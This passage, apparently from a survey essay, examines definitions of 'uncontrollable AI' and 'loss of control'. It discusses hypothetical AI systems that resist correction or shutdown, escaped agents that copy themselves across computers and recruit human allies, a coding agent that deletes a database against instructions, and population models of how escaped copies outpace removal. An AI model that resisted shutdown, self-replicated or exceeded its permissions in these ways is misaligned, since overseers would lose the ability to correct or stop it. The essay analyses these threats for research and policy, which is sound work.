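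He also objects that the older terms are human-centred. They suggest that nothing can go wrong until machines are smarter than people, and they can lead readers to think that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious or copy the human brain. This is his best reason, and later events support it. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, and delayed it over its possible hacking ability, while outsiders were arguing about how its mind compared with a person's. "Uncontrollable" also involves a comparison with people, because they are the ones trying to control the AI, but it covers only the abilities that affect whether they succeed.

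The third reason, that AGI and superintelligence sound like science fiction, is much weaker than it was in 2022. The term AGI has since appeared in a commercial contract and in briefings to reporters. "Uncontrollable AI" also sounds like science fiction, since novelists were writing about machines taking over long before computers existed. Von Wendt told commenters that writers like himself may make it harder to think clearly about the future. One of them replied that the problem is which fiction people remember, since in many stories humans stay comfortably in charge of human-level machines.

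His last reason concerns money and ambition. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind exist to build AGI, so they would fight any attempt to ban it, but few developers would defend building something uncontrollable. He was right that few would defend it. Von Wendt quoted with approval a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about these risks, about not being "stupid enough" to create something people couldn't control. By late 2026 the leaders of AI laboratories were themselves warning about losing control. But they still aimed to build AGI, and a company can oppose uncontrollable AI in general while insisting that its own next model is controllable. Von Wendt's term is easy to agree on because people can accept it before arguing about which systems it covers.

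Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would give people great power and make it easy for them to create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI gets out of control. Many people find a runaway superintelligence implausible and therefore mistakenly dismiss existential risk. If he is right, leading every warning with the word "uncontrollable" could make this mistake more common.

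### "Rogue AI" and other suggestions

Readers of the companion post mostly liked the proposal. One commenter thought it would appeal to engineers, who may find AGI far-fetched but would never accept software that could destabilise a factory. They also argued that talk of superintelligence had backfired by exciting the people who wanted to build it, and noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before founding OpenAI.

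Another reader preferred "rogue AI" because it is shorter. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses this term in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He says people may lose control of an AI when it can act in the world without anyone checking its actions, in ways that could be catastrophic. But "rogue" describes how a system behaves, while "uncontrollable" describes what people can do about it. An agent that breaks its rules has gone rogue even if people can still control it, for example by shutting it down an hour later.

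The term "uncontrollable" has its own drawback, because many writers already associate it with superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives "uncontrollable superintelligence" as a typical scenario in conventional accounts of an AI takeover. Readers who make the same association will miss the distinction von Wendt wanted to draw.

### Three related ideas

Carlsmith's report is about systems that have advanced capability, make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness in his sense. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These properties don't imply that people can't stop the systems. Carlsmith reaches that conclusion separately, through the further premises that some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing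 more than a trillion dollars of damage, and that this power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. In 2021 he estimated the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

Researchers can look for Carlsmith's three properties before any conflict takes place. Von Wendt's definition more directly describes what people fear, but it gives researchers less idea of what to look for.

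Carlsmith also distinguishes passive disasters from adversarial ones. Contamination from a melted nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it is not "trying" to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would adjust its plans to defeat the clean-up. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the passive kind, while von Wendt's game of dominance only makes sense for adversaries.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, came closer to von Wendt's idea, two years before him. They introduced the term "prepotent AI" for AI that would transform the world and that people could not stop once someone had deployed it. They also argued that AI could threaten human survival without being AGI or superintelligent. Prepotence requires an enormous effect, so an AI that nobody could remove from a few thousand office computers would not be prepotent. Critch and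 Krueger list several ways a misaligned prepotent system might come into use. In one, its makers do not recognise that it is prepotent, and the makers of an uncontrollable AI, in von Wendt's sense, could equally fail to recognise that it is uncontrollable.

Roman Yampolskiy applies "uncontrollable" to superintelligence as a class, arguing that no method could keep one under control, whoever opposed it. Von Wendt found the arguments convincing and cited Yampolskiy for the possibility that alignment has no solution. But von Wendt's own definition can apply to a single system in a single setting, and a better-prepared opponent might be able to control that same system.

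### The definition applied to the five test systems

The table applies von Wendt's, Carlsmith's and Critch and Krueger's ideas to the five systems introduced earlier.

| System | Uncontrollable (von Wendt)? | Carlsmith's three properties? | Prepotent (Critch and Krueger)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No. It contains no AI and cannot adapt when people repair the flaw | No | No |
| Grid controller | No, but stopping it may cause a blackout | No. It does not model power over people | No. People can stop it |
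| Escaped agents | Depends on who is trying to stop them | Possibly | No |
| Obedient superintelligence | Not for its owner | Yes | Not while its owner can stop it |
| Resistant superintelligence | Yes, if it can defeat nearly every countermeasure | Yes | Yes, if it also transforms the world |

The grid controller exposes a weakness in the definition. Its off switch works, so it has not countered anything, but the operators dare not use the switch because they have forgotten how to run the grid by hand. On a strict reading, they are still in control. If the test is whether people have a countermeasure whose consequences they can accept, they may not be, even though the program did nothing to cause this.

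Whether the escaped agents are uncontrollable depends on who is trying to stop them. They have already beaten the people who built their test environment. They might also be uncontrollable for a small hospital with two technicians, holding out on its computers for weeks, but only a nuisance for a large cloud company, which can cut off any machine it owns and might stop them in an afternoon. A system can therefore become uncontrollable without changing, if its opponents get weaker or more dependent on it, and better defences can make it controllable again.

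The agents also show that uncontrollability comes in degrees. Between a program that anyone can delete and one that nobody can stop, there are systems that people could stop only slowly, or only by destroying something valuable. Von Wendt makes a similar point about tyrants. Anyone can in principle "turn off" a tyrant, but tyrants take care to make that hard, and some are never stopped.

Von Wendt does not consider an AI uncontrollable if it always asks people for feedback and reliably accepts it, which suggests that he would say the same of an obedient superintelligence. O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues extend the idea to human-machine systems, such as a company or state that sets the goals while its AI does the hacking or plans the strategy. A dictator with a superintelligence could be uncontrollable in this sense to everyone else, even if the machine obeys the dictator's every order.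 O'Connell and colleagues expect such a partnership to be unstable, because the people would rely on the AI more and more until they were figureheads.

Suppose a different superintelligence would resist correction, but its goal happens to match what its owner wants. The owner never tries to correct it, so it never resists. It would behave just like the obedient one until the owner gave an order that conflicted with its goal, so a system could be uncontrollable for years before anyone found out. Von Wendt allows that an uncontrollable AI with the right goal might be good for humanity, though he doubts it.

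## What counts as losing control

"Uncontrollable" describes what a system could do if people tried to stop it. Loss of control is an event in which people who could direct, change or stop a system no longer reliably can. Either can exist without the other. If a company switched on a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to correct it, the system would be uncontrollable from the start, but the company would not have lost control because it never had any. A hospital whose only technician leaves without handing over the passwords has lost control of its scheduling software, but the software is not uncontrollable, since it does nothing to resist and a competent engineer could soon get back in.

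Emergency planners need to know which events should trigger a plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It urged governments and developers to agree on a definition. Ten months later, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) noted that there was still no generally accepted definition.

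### The main definitions

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments, defined loss of control as general-purpose AI coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The original *Singapore Consensus* (2025) used similar words but gave AGI as an example of the AI it meant. Another version, which Chinese and international scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025, left out the phrase about regaining control and added the danger of catastrophe.

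| Definition | Capability required | Can people regain control? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose AI | No clear path | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose AI | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | None, apart from the cost of regaining control |
| RAND, 2025 | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Not specified | Unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences |
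| Shanghai statement, 2025 | General-purpose AI | Not specified | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced AI "such as AGI" | No clear path | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Advanced AI | No clear path | None |

None of these definitions requires superintelligence. The first Singapore wording included AGI only as an example, and Casper and Mindermann dropped it in 2026. But the words "general-purpose" exclude the grid controller and the worm, regardless of the harm they cause. A survey of definitions by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some researchers tie loss of control to AI more intelligent than people, and others to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) mentions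 no level of ability. It describes models straying so far from their authorised limits that an operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes.

The 2025 wording, "no clear path", describes what people know, whereas the 2026 report's "extremely costly or impossible" describes how hard recovery is. Suppose the only way to stop a system were to cut off a country's internet for a month. The 2026 wording includes this case, but the 2025 wording arguably excludes it because the path is clear. If a simple command would stop the system but nobody had found it, the 2025 wording would apply and the 2026 wording might not. Under the newer wording, loss of control depends more on whether people still have a countermeasure whose consequences they could accept.

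The Safety Report's definition also requires the AI to be "outside of anyone's control." If a criminal steals a model and runs it, the developer loses control of that copy but the criminal gains it, so the theft does not meet the definition. Uuk and colleagues instead define loss of control from the developer's point of view.

RAND and the Shanghai signatories include harm in their definitions, which excludes trivial failures but makes a loss of control harder to recognise early. Suppose the agents escaped last night and have done no damage yet. Under the Safety Report's definition, investigators need to find out how hard it would be to regain control. Under RAND's, they must also judge whether the consequences could be catastrophic.

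### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when the AI system works against human oversight, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, even if the system doesn't resist. Von Wendt's term "uncontrollable" fits active loss much better, since people can passively lose control of a system that would stop if someone told it to.

The House of Lords Library, which prepares research for members of the British parliament's upper house, lists several causes of passive loss of control. AI decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to check. People may trust automated decisions too much, which is known as automation bias. Competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. Active loss of control can be deliberate, if someone designs a system to be hard to control in order to harm others or protect it from interference. It can also be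 unintended, if the system is misaligned.

There is some evidence for the habits that could lead to passive loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of AI support being introduced. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. These results concern individual skill and attention. They fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to take back decisions it had handed to AI, and the report treats such wider effects as highly speculative.

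Some routes don't fit either category neatly. Casper and Mindermann note that people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The person who releases such an agent gives up control in a single decision, without drifting into dependence and without the agent resisting. Casper and Mindermann also include gradual changes in which AI gains economic, cultural and political influence.

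Gruetzemacher similarly divides loss of control into adversarial and accidental, because responders need different tools for each. Accidental loss includes cases where agents interact too fast for people to intervene, perhaps draining energy supplies or financial markets as they compete. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers like those that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges, since the trouble should end once the systems are disconnected. An adversarial system adapts to the response. It might leave dormant copies of itself on many devices, so responders would have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything.

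One kind of loss can also make the other more likely. A country that has forgotten how to run its hospitals without AI has fewer countermeasures it can safely use if the AI later resists.

### How severe a loss has to be

To clarify the term, Stix and colleagues studied the scenarios that researchers describe as losing control. They reviewed 130 works and kept passages that explained in detail how AI could cause an outcome. They checked these against four definitions: the 2025 versions in the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, one in an EU code and one in a US Senate bill. Forty scenarios fitted at least one definition, but only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction. Two involved engineered pandemics and two involved failures of critical infrastructure, while the rest covered war, a cybersecurity incident,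 economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

The researchers placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic damage as a proxy for both, converting dollars into a score:

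$\text{score} = 100 \times \dfrac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment that counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, for which no established dollar figure was found.

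| Category | Description | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | 0 | A coding agent deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people take the systems offline |
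| Strict loss of control | Maximum, permanent damage | 4 | Human extinction |

None of the 12 scenarios fell below the lower boundary, so Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. They worry that a vague definition will lead people to raise false alarms over minor failures, making the real threat less credible. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings, and that people may not be able to tell when they lost control.

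The three categories usefully name very different events, but the evidence for their boundaries is thin. Researchers writing about the dangers of future AI naturally choose dramatic outcomes, so the lack of minor ones may reflect what they consider worth writing about rather than what they think the term means. The scenarios don't determine the lower boundary either, because all of them cost at least $30 billion. A boundary at $10 billion would have sorted all 12 the same way, and so would one at $100 million, the threshold that the US assessment used for earthquakes and floods.

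The graph also has problems. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore could not show a severe but brief disaster, or a mild but lasting one. Half of the damage estimates are the researchers' own rough calculations. They acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate. They also left out human disempowerment, an important form of passive loss, because it is so uncertain.

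A more basic difficulty is that serious damage and loss of control can each occur without the other. Suppose nobody can remove the escaped agents from a few thousand office computers, but they do little harm. This is too hard to contain to be a deviation and does too little damage to be a bounded loss. A faulty trading program that loses $2 billion before someone switches it off would cross the lower boundary, even though one click was enough to stop it.

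### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most definitions of losing control concern people's control over AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from people's control over the things they care about, such as their food supply. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't show control either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

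A group controls a goal if it has at least one system available that can reliably achieve it. The system can include employees and institutions as well as machines. People can control one goal but not another. A delivery company, for instance, can control when parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for control, and the grid controller example shows how each can fail.

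To control an AI, people must be able to set its goals and change them later. A government might decide that hospitals should get electricity before factories during a shortage. If nobody remembers how to enter the new priorities into the AI program that distributes electricity, the government can't put its decision into effect, even though the program would accept the change.

Achieving a goal also takes a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. The grid program's loop runs very quickly. The operators who supervise it need their own loop, which fails at the decision stage. They can read their screens and reach the off switch, but they can no longer tell from the readings what to do.

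The third requirement is requisite variety, an idea from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. A system must have enough responses to meet the disturbances it faces. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, as does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year. If ten kinds of fault each need a different remedy and a system has only seven remedies, it can't fix three of them. The grid program may have hundreds of responses, but its operators can only leave it running or turn it off. Neither will help if a storm brings down a line in a way the program can't handle.

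Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. If the grid program cuts this year's costs by overloading old transformers, it may undermine the country's goal of reliable power next year. Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment often reduces variety. If a delivery company forbids its drivers to leave their planned routes, they are easier to manage, but they can't take a detour when a road closes.

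As long as the program works, the country gets its electricity, so by this definition the country still controls that goal, but it has lost control at a lower level, over how the electricity gets there. If a fault exceeds the program's abilities, the country loses control of the higher goal too, even though the program hasn't gained control of anything. Chin and colleagues stress that AI can cause such losses through disruption alone. If courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, they may lose the ability to establish facts, even if every program involved follows its user's instructions.

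They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that the potential for this has "existed for a long time". But their definition also covers ordinary technical failures, such as the heater in the blizzard, and even a truck driver's heart attack, which has nothing to do with AI. If people lose control in this sense every day, being told that they have lost it is not much of a warning.

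Chin and colleagues can reply that control comes in degrees, that nobody ever has complete control, and that one should always specify who has lost control and at what level. This makes their framework useful for working out why something went wrong, but emergency planners would still need a measure of severity to set a threshold. The conclusion about superintelligence follows largely from the breadth of the definition, and it lends little support to von Wendt's stronger claim that an AI that isn't superintelligent could defeat people trying to stop it.

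The framework does cover a danger that measures of damage would leave out. If an uncontrollable AI happened to share people's goals, it would not harm them, but they would already have lost the ability to change those goals.

### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers have long treated accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. Traditional methods are best at tracing an accident to a broken component. STPA also looks for dangerous interactions between components that all behave as intended.

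Analysts first list losses (outcomes they want to prevent) and hazards (system states that could lead to those losses). They map who or what controls each process and what information reaches the controller. Then they look for unsafe control actions, including correct actions that come too late, and work out what could cause them.

On the power grid, a loss might be a hospital without electricity, and a hazard might be an overloaded line. Suppose the program disconnects an overheating line. A technician at a substation sees that the line is down and reconnects it, following a rule written before the program existed. Both did their jobs, but together they may destroy the line. An analyst who looked only for faulty software or human error could miss the problem, which is that neither had information about what the other was doing.

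From this point of view, loss of control is usually a hazard that may lead to harm. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with the position of another researcher, Gomez, that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself, whatever happens next. The disagreement affects whether a definition should require further damage. If Gomez is right, people have a reason to object to a machine they cannot overrule, even if it is benevolent.

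The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, by a researcher who modelled these risks for the British government in 2024, calls "loss of control" a slippery term and recommends systems thinking to clarify it. One lesson is that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single part. But Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control system in operation. They did not fully address groups of AI agents or self-modifying systems, and they consider it an open question whether the method can be applied to AGI or superintelligence. The method requires an analyst to map the control structure, and the map would be wrong if an AI secretly gained new permissions.

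### Whether more control is always better

Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control, ranging from literal obedience to full delegation. The more freedom a system has to interpret its orders, the harder its behaviour is to predict. Uuk and colleagues base their definition of loss of control on the two middle kinds, in which the system applies common sense or works out what people meant. Under this definition, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

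Control may not require predicting what a system will do. A shepherd can't predict the path of every sheep but can still get the flock into a pen. Similarly, the owner of a chess program may be unable to guess its next move but can close the program at any time.

Yampolskiy counts handing all decisions to AI as a loss of control, even if the AI did only what it believed people would approve of. Chin and colleagues are more favourable to delegation. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people tend to gain control in some areas by giving it up in others. For example, managers who let skilled employees choose their own methods may be more likely to get the results they want. The two positions are easier to reconcile if delegation counts as a loss of control only when people can't take the decisions back. By that test, the grid operators have lost control because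 they can't take over from their program, whereas a company that can reassign a driver who keeps getting lost has not.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested in 2022 that some forms of control over AI might be morally bad. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but control over others can be bad, and slavery is the extreme case. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. This would let people intervene while avoiding the total domination Nyholm objects to.

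Control can also be bad for people other than the controller. If a dictator owns an obedient superintelligence, the Safety Report's definition does not apply, because it covers only systems outside "anyone's" control. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the dictator's subjects may have lost control of almost everything they care about.

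## Whether an AI needs general or superhuman intelligence to escape control

Most definitions of losing control do not mention superintelligence, but that only shows how researchers use the phrase. In practice, an AI might still have to be extraordinarily intelligent to get away from people who are determined to stop it. Von Wendt thinks it would not, and his reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

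1. Escaping control means beating particular opponents in a particular setting.
2. Beating them takes some skills, but not every skill that people have.
3. An AI can have those skills and still be worse than people at much else.
4. An AI can therefore be uncontrollable without being AGI, let alone superintelligent.

The conclusion follows only if "uncontrollable" means that those particular opponents cannot control the AI, so much of the disagreement is about how strong an opponent to assume.

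### The setting

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the capabilities an AI would need to undermine human control depend on how people deploy it and what safeguards they have. Better safeguards raise the minimum capabilities needed, but nobody knows what that minimum is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three broad abilities that would matter: hiding behaviour from oversight, planning and acting alone in complex surroundings, and evading attempts to regain control. Experts disagree about which combination an AI would need and how good it would have to be at each.

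Stix and colleagues found the same lack of agreement, even on whether an AI would have to be able to copy itself. They therefore recommend that governments focus on three things outside the AI, which people can change today. The first is the deployment context, meaning the job the AI does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is less dangerous than one that helps to aim its missiles. The second is the AI's affordances, the means it has of affecting the world, such as an email system or an internet connection. The third is its permissions, meaning what its operators authorise it to do with those means. For instance, an agent that can open a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them.

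Suppose a company runs the same model in two places. One copy sorts invoices on a computer with no internet connection. The other manages the company's cloud computing, with permission to open accounts and issue passwords. The copies are equally intelligent, but the invoice sorter would have to find a flaw in its computer's isolation to affect anything outside, while the cloud manager could already rent computers and start more copies of itself.

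Stix and colleagues expect restrictions like these to become harder to maintain. An AI with fewer permissions is less useful, so companies and armies will have reasons to grant more. A much more capable AI might persuade people to give it extra permissions, or get round the limits in a way nobody foresaw. An AI's setting can therefore matter more than its ability while people control that setting, but a sufficiently capable AI could change it.

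They call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, but they don't estimate how likely it is in any given year. If the chance were 1% a year, the cumulative chance would take about 69 years to reach 50%.

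### Which skills it takes

Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence assumes an AI with every mental ability it would need to take over the world. In the 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala considered an AI with only those abilities. It might be poor at most things, and so not superintelligent, but it would be just as able to take over. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala thinks they could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

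How capable an AI would have to be to pose a serious threat depends on the defences it faces. An AI that can design a dangerous virus is less of a threat to a world that can produce and distribute a vaccine within weeks. In some positions, an AI would need very little skill. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

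Sotala also sets a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala's major strategic advantage need only be enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious harm across the world and at least 10 million deaths. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have had a major strategic advantage, even though it never dominated the world.

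A major strategic advantage concerns how much harm an AI could do, whereas uncontrollability concerns how hard it is to stop. An AI that designed biological weapons for a terrorist group might still shut down when told to. An AI can use hacking and manipulation both to do damage and to keep people from switching it off, but biological weapons would protect it from being switched off only if it threatened people with them.

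An escaping AI could have uneven abilities. The model in the earlier example beats every living mathematician and programmer, but is too forgetful and too poor at judging people to be AGI by most definitions. If its developers kept it in a badly built enclosure, it might still break out and start copies of itself on other computers, since this would not require long-term memory or an understanding of people.

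A program as narrow as AlphaGo could not escape control, however well it played Go, because escaping requires planning and acting in complex surroundings, which is quite a broad ability. Sotala's range may be right for causing a catastrophe, but it probably starts too low for escaping control.

### Numbers in place of brilliance

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more intelligent than people might defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumed that the AIs would turn on people together and did not address why they might.

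His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that the first AI to match people at nearly all intellectual work would take $10^{30}$ calculations to train and $10^{14}$ a second to run. The computing that trained it would then be enough to run it for

$10^{30} / 10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds

which is about 300 million years. That is the same as 300 million copies working for one year, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers, there could soon be billions of them.

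In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates fewer but faster copies. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at 100 times human speed could in principle do as much in a year as 100 million people, though he notes that they might have to wait for slower software or the physical world.

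Karnofsky expects that AIs could avoid having their servers unplugged by recruiting people to rent property and computers for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. Limiting the number of AIs would not necessarily help, because the unused computers would still exist. A single AI that escaped could hack into a few servers, copy itself and pay human allies to rent more.

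Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the copies working together. If most of them remained loyal to their operators, people could use them to find and shut down the rest. Each copy can also do almost anything a person can do from a computer, so it is AGI by most definitions. The whole population might be a superintelligence, since Bostrom allows one to consist of many lesser minds. At most, Karnofsky shows that no single machine would have to be superintelligent.

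Like Karnofsky's argument, an earlier one by the machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, is limited because it starts from general AI. Krakovna would consider general AI an existential risk even if she knew for certain that an intelligence explosion was impossible. She argues that a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and that many researchers would be tempted to skip containment because it is inconvenient. Slower progress would not guarantee safety, because governments might fail to keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach human level. Only Sotala's argument bears directly on whether something less than AGI could escape.

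### A simple model of copying

Krakovna compares an escaped AI with a computer virus, which can be hard to get rid of without being intelligent at all. The following model, an illustration with invented numbers, separates the two properties. Each copy of an AI produces new copies at an average rate of $b$ a day, and people remove copies at a rate of $d$ a day. If $N_0$ copies escape, the number after $t$ days is

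$N(t) = N_0 e^{(b-d)t}$

Suppose 10 copies escape, with $b$ = 0.5 and $d$ = 0.4. Their number doubles about every seven days and reaches about 4,030 after 60 days. If defenders then raise $d$ to 0.6, they clear the copies in about 83 days. If they raise it after 30 days instead, they face only about 200 copies and clear them in 53 days.

The formula does not include intelligence, so a worm with no AI in it could follow the same curve, and a brilliant AI would die out if people removed its copies faster than it made them. Intelligence matters when it changes the rates. Suppose each new countermeasure raises $d$ to 0.6, but the copies get around it after five days. Then $d$ drops back to 0.4 for ten days, until the defenders have another countermeasure ready. The population grows by about 65% in each 15-day cycle. If each countermeasure instead worked for ten days and the next was ready five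 days later, the population would shrink by about 39% per cycle. To survive, the AI has to adapt faster than its opponents on this one problem, even if it is worse than them at everything else.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) derived the same kind of curve for agents that hack into computers to run more agents. In their version, each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and a success adds $\kappa$ agents on average. A fraction $\mu$ of the existing agents disappears during each attempt. The population grows only if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. For example, if a success adds two agents and defenders remove 40% of the population during each attempt, more than one attempt in five has to succeed.

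When agents work alone, this threshold concerns only how capable each one is. If they work together, a larger group may be more likely to succeed, so size matters too. Let $p_{ref}$ be the chance that a group of $N_{ref}$ agents succeeds, and $p_{crit}$ the chance it would need in order to grow. The population takes off once it is larger than

$N_{crit} = N_{ref} \left( \dfrac{1 - p_{ref}}{1 - p_{crit}} \right)^{1/\beta}$

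where $\beta$ measures how much a group gains from extra members. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20%, so they die out. With $\beta$ = 0.035, a group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow. Someone who tested only the 16 would wrongly conclude that the agents could not spread.

The figure of 463 is not a forecast. Halving $\beta$ would raise it to about 13,400. The model also assumes that the agents never run short of computers to take over, and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group is near such a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents.

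Removing escaped copies faster than they reproduce may not eliminate them if more keep escaping. In the earlier illustration, suppose that defenders keep $d$ at 0.6, but 20 legitimately run copies escape each day. The escaped population would then settle at 200 instead of disappearing. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that if the legitimate population keeps expanding, the expected number of escaped copies can grow without limit, even though each leaves fewer than one successor on average.

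Organisations that deploy agents can reduce some of these rates in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests limits on how many copies can exist and how much they can spend in total. Organisations can set these limits without deciding whether the agents are AGI.

### The collapse objection

The arguments so far consider an AI that has to beat a company or a security team, or outpace a rate of removal. A whole society would be much harder to beat, because it would keep trying new ways to stop the AI. One could therefore accept that a fairly limited AI might escape an enclosure but deny that it could stay out of control for long.

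If technical measures failed, a society could cut off electricity, freeze bank accounts, arrest the AI's accomplices or order every data centre to inspect its machines. It would also look for whatever the AI was worst at and exploit it. Investigators facing the brilliant but forgetful programmer might place an informer, whom it would probably misjudge, among its human helpers. They might also force it to restart repeatedly so that it lost track of its plans.

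Ashby's principle of requisite variety implies that the AI would need a suitable response to every kind of countermeasure, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Dealing with unfamiliar problems in many fields is much of what people mean by general intelligence. The AI's opponents would also include the world's best hackers, detectives and strategists, working in large organisations and using AI of their own. To keep beating them, the AI would have to be better than the best people at nearly every relevant skill.

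On this view, any AI that a whole society could not control would in effect be general or superintelligent, so "uncontrollable AI" would be just a new name for the systems people were already worried about.

### Replies to the objection

The objection assumes that society would respond about as well as it could. Krakovna doubts this because institutions react slowly and people are bad at coordinating. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, once self-copying agents have spread across many organisations, nobody has the authority to shut them all down. People who depend on an AI may also be unwilling to use the countermeasures they have, like the grid operators who are afraid to press their off switch.

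Changing tactics doesn't always help either. Cadotte describes two sets of rules that would each wipe out a population of copies if used alone but make it grow if people alternate between them. Suppose one rule eliminates every copy in Europe but lets each copy in Asia start two in Europe, while the other does the reverse. Under either rule alone, the copies are gone within two generations. If all the copies start in the region that the current rule spares and people switch rules every generation, the population doubles each time. Real defenders would probably notice this, but the example shows that a society can make things worse even while constantly adapting.

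An AI might also get help with the things it does badly. Human allies could deal with people for it, or it could pay for expertise. Karnofsky suggests that AIs with a secure base and enough destructive power could make people reluctant to attack them, as many small countries do today. One strong ability could then protect an AI against many countermeasures. This reply is only partly convincing, because managing allies and making credible threats also require understanding people well.

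The phrase "in effect" is also a problem. An AI that defeats every attempt to stop it but cannot follow a melody or drive a car would not get full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues, and might not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. If it counts as superintelligent simply because nobody can stop it, the objection is true by definition and gives regulators no way to recognise such an AI in advance. They would still have to test for the particular skills that make an AI hard to stop.

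### How severe a loss each argument supports

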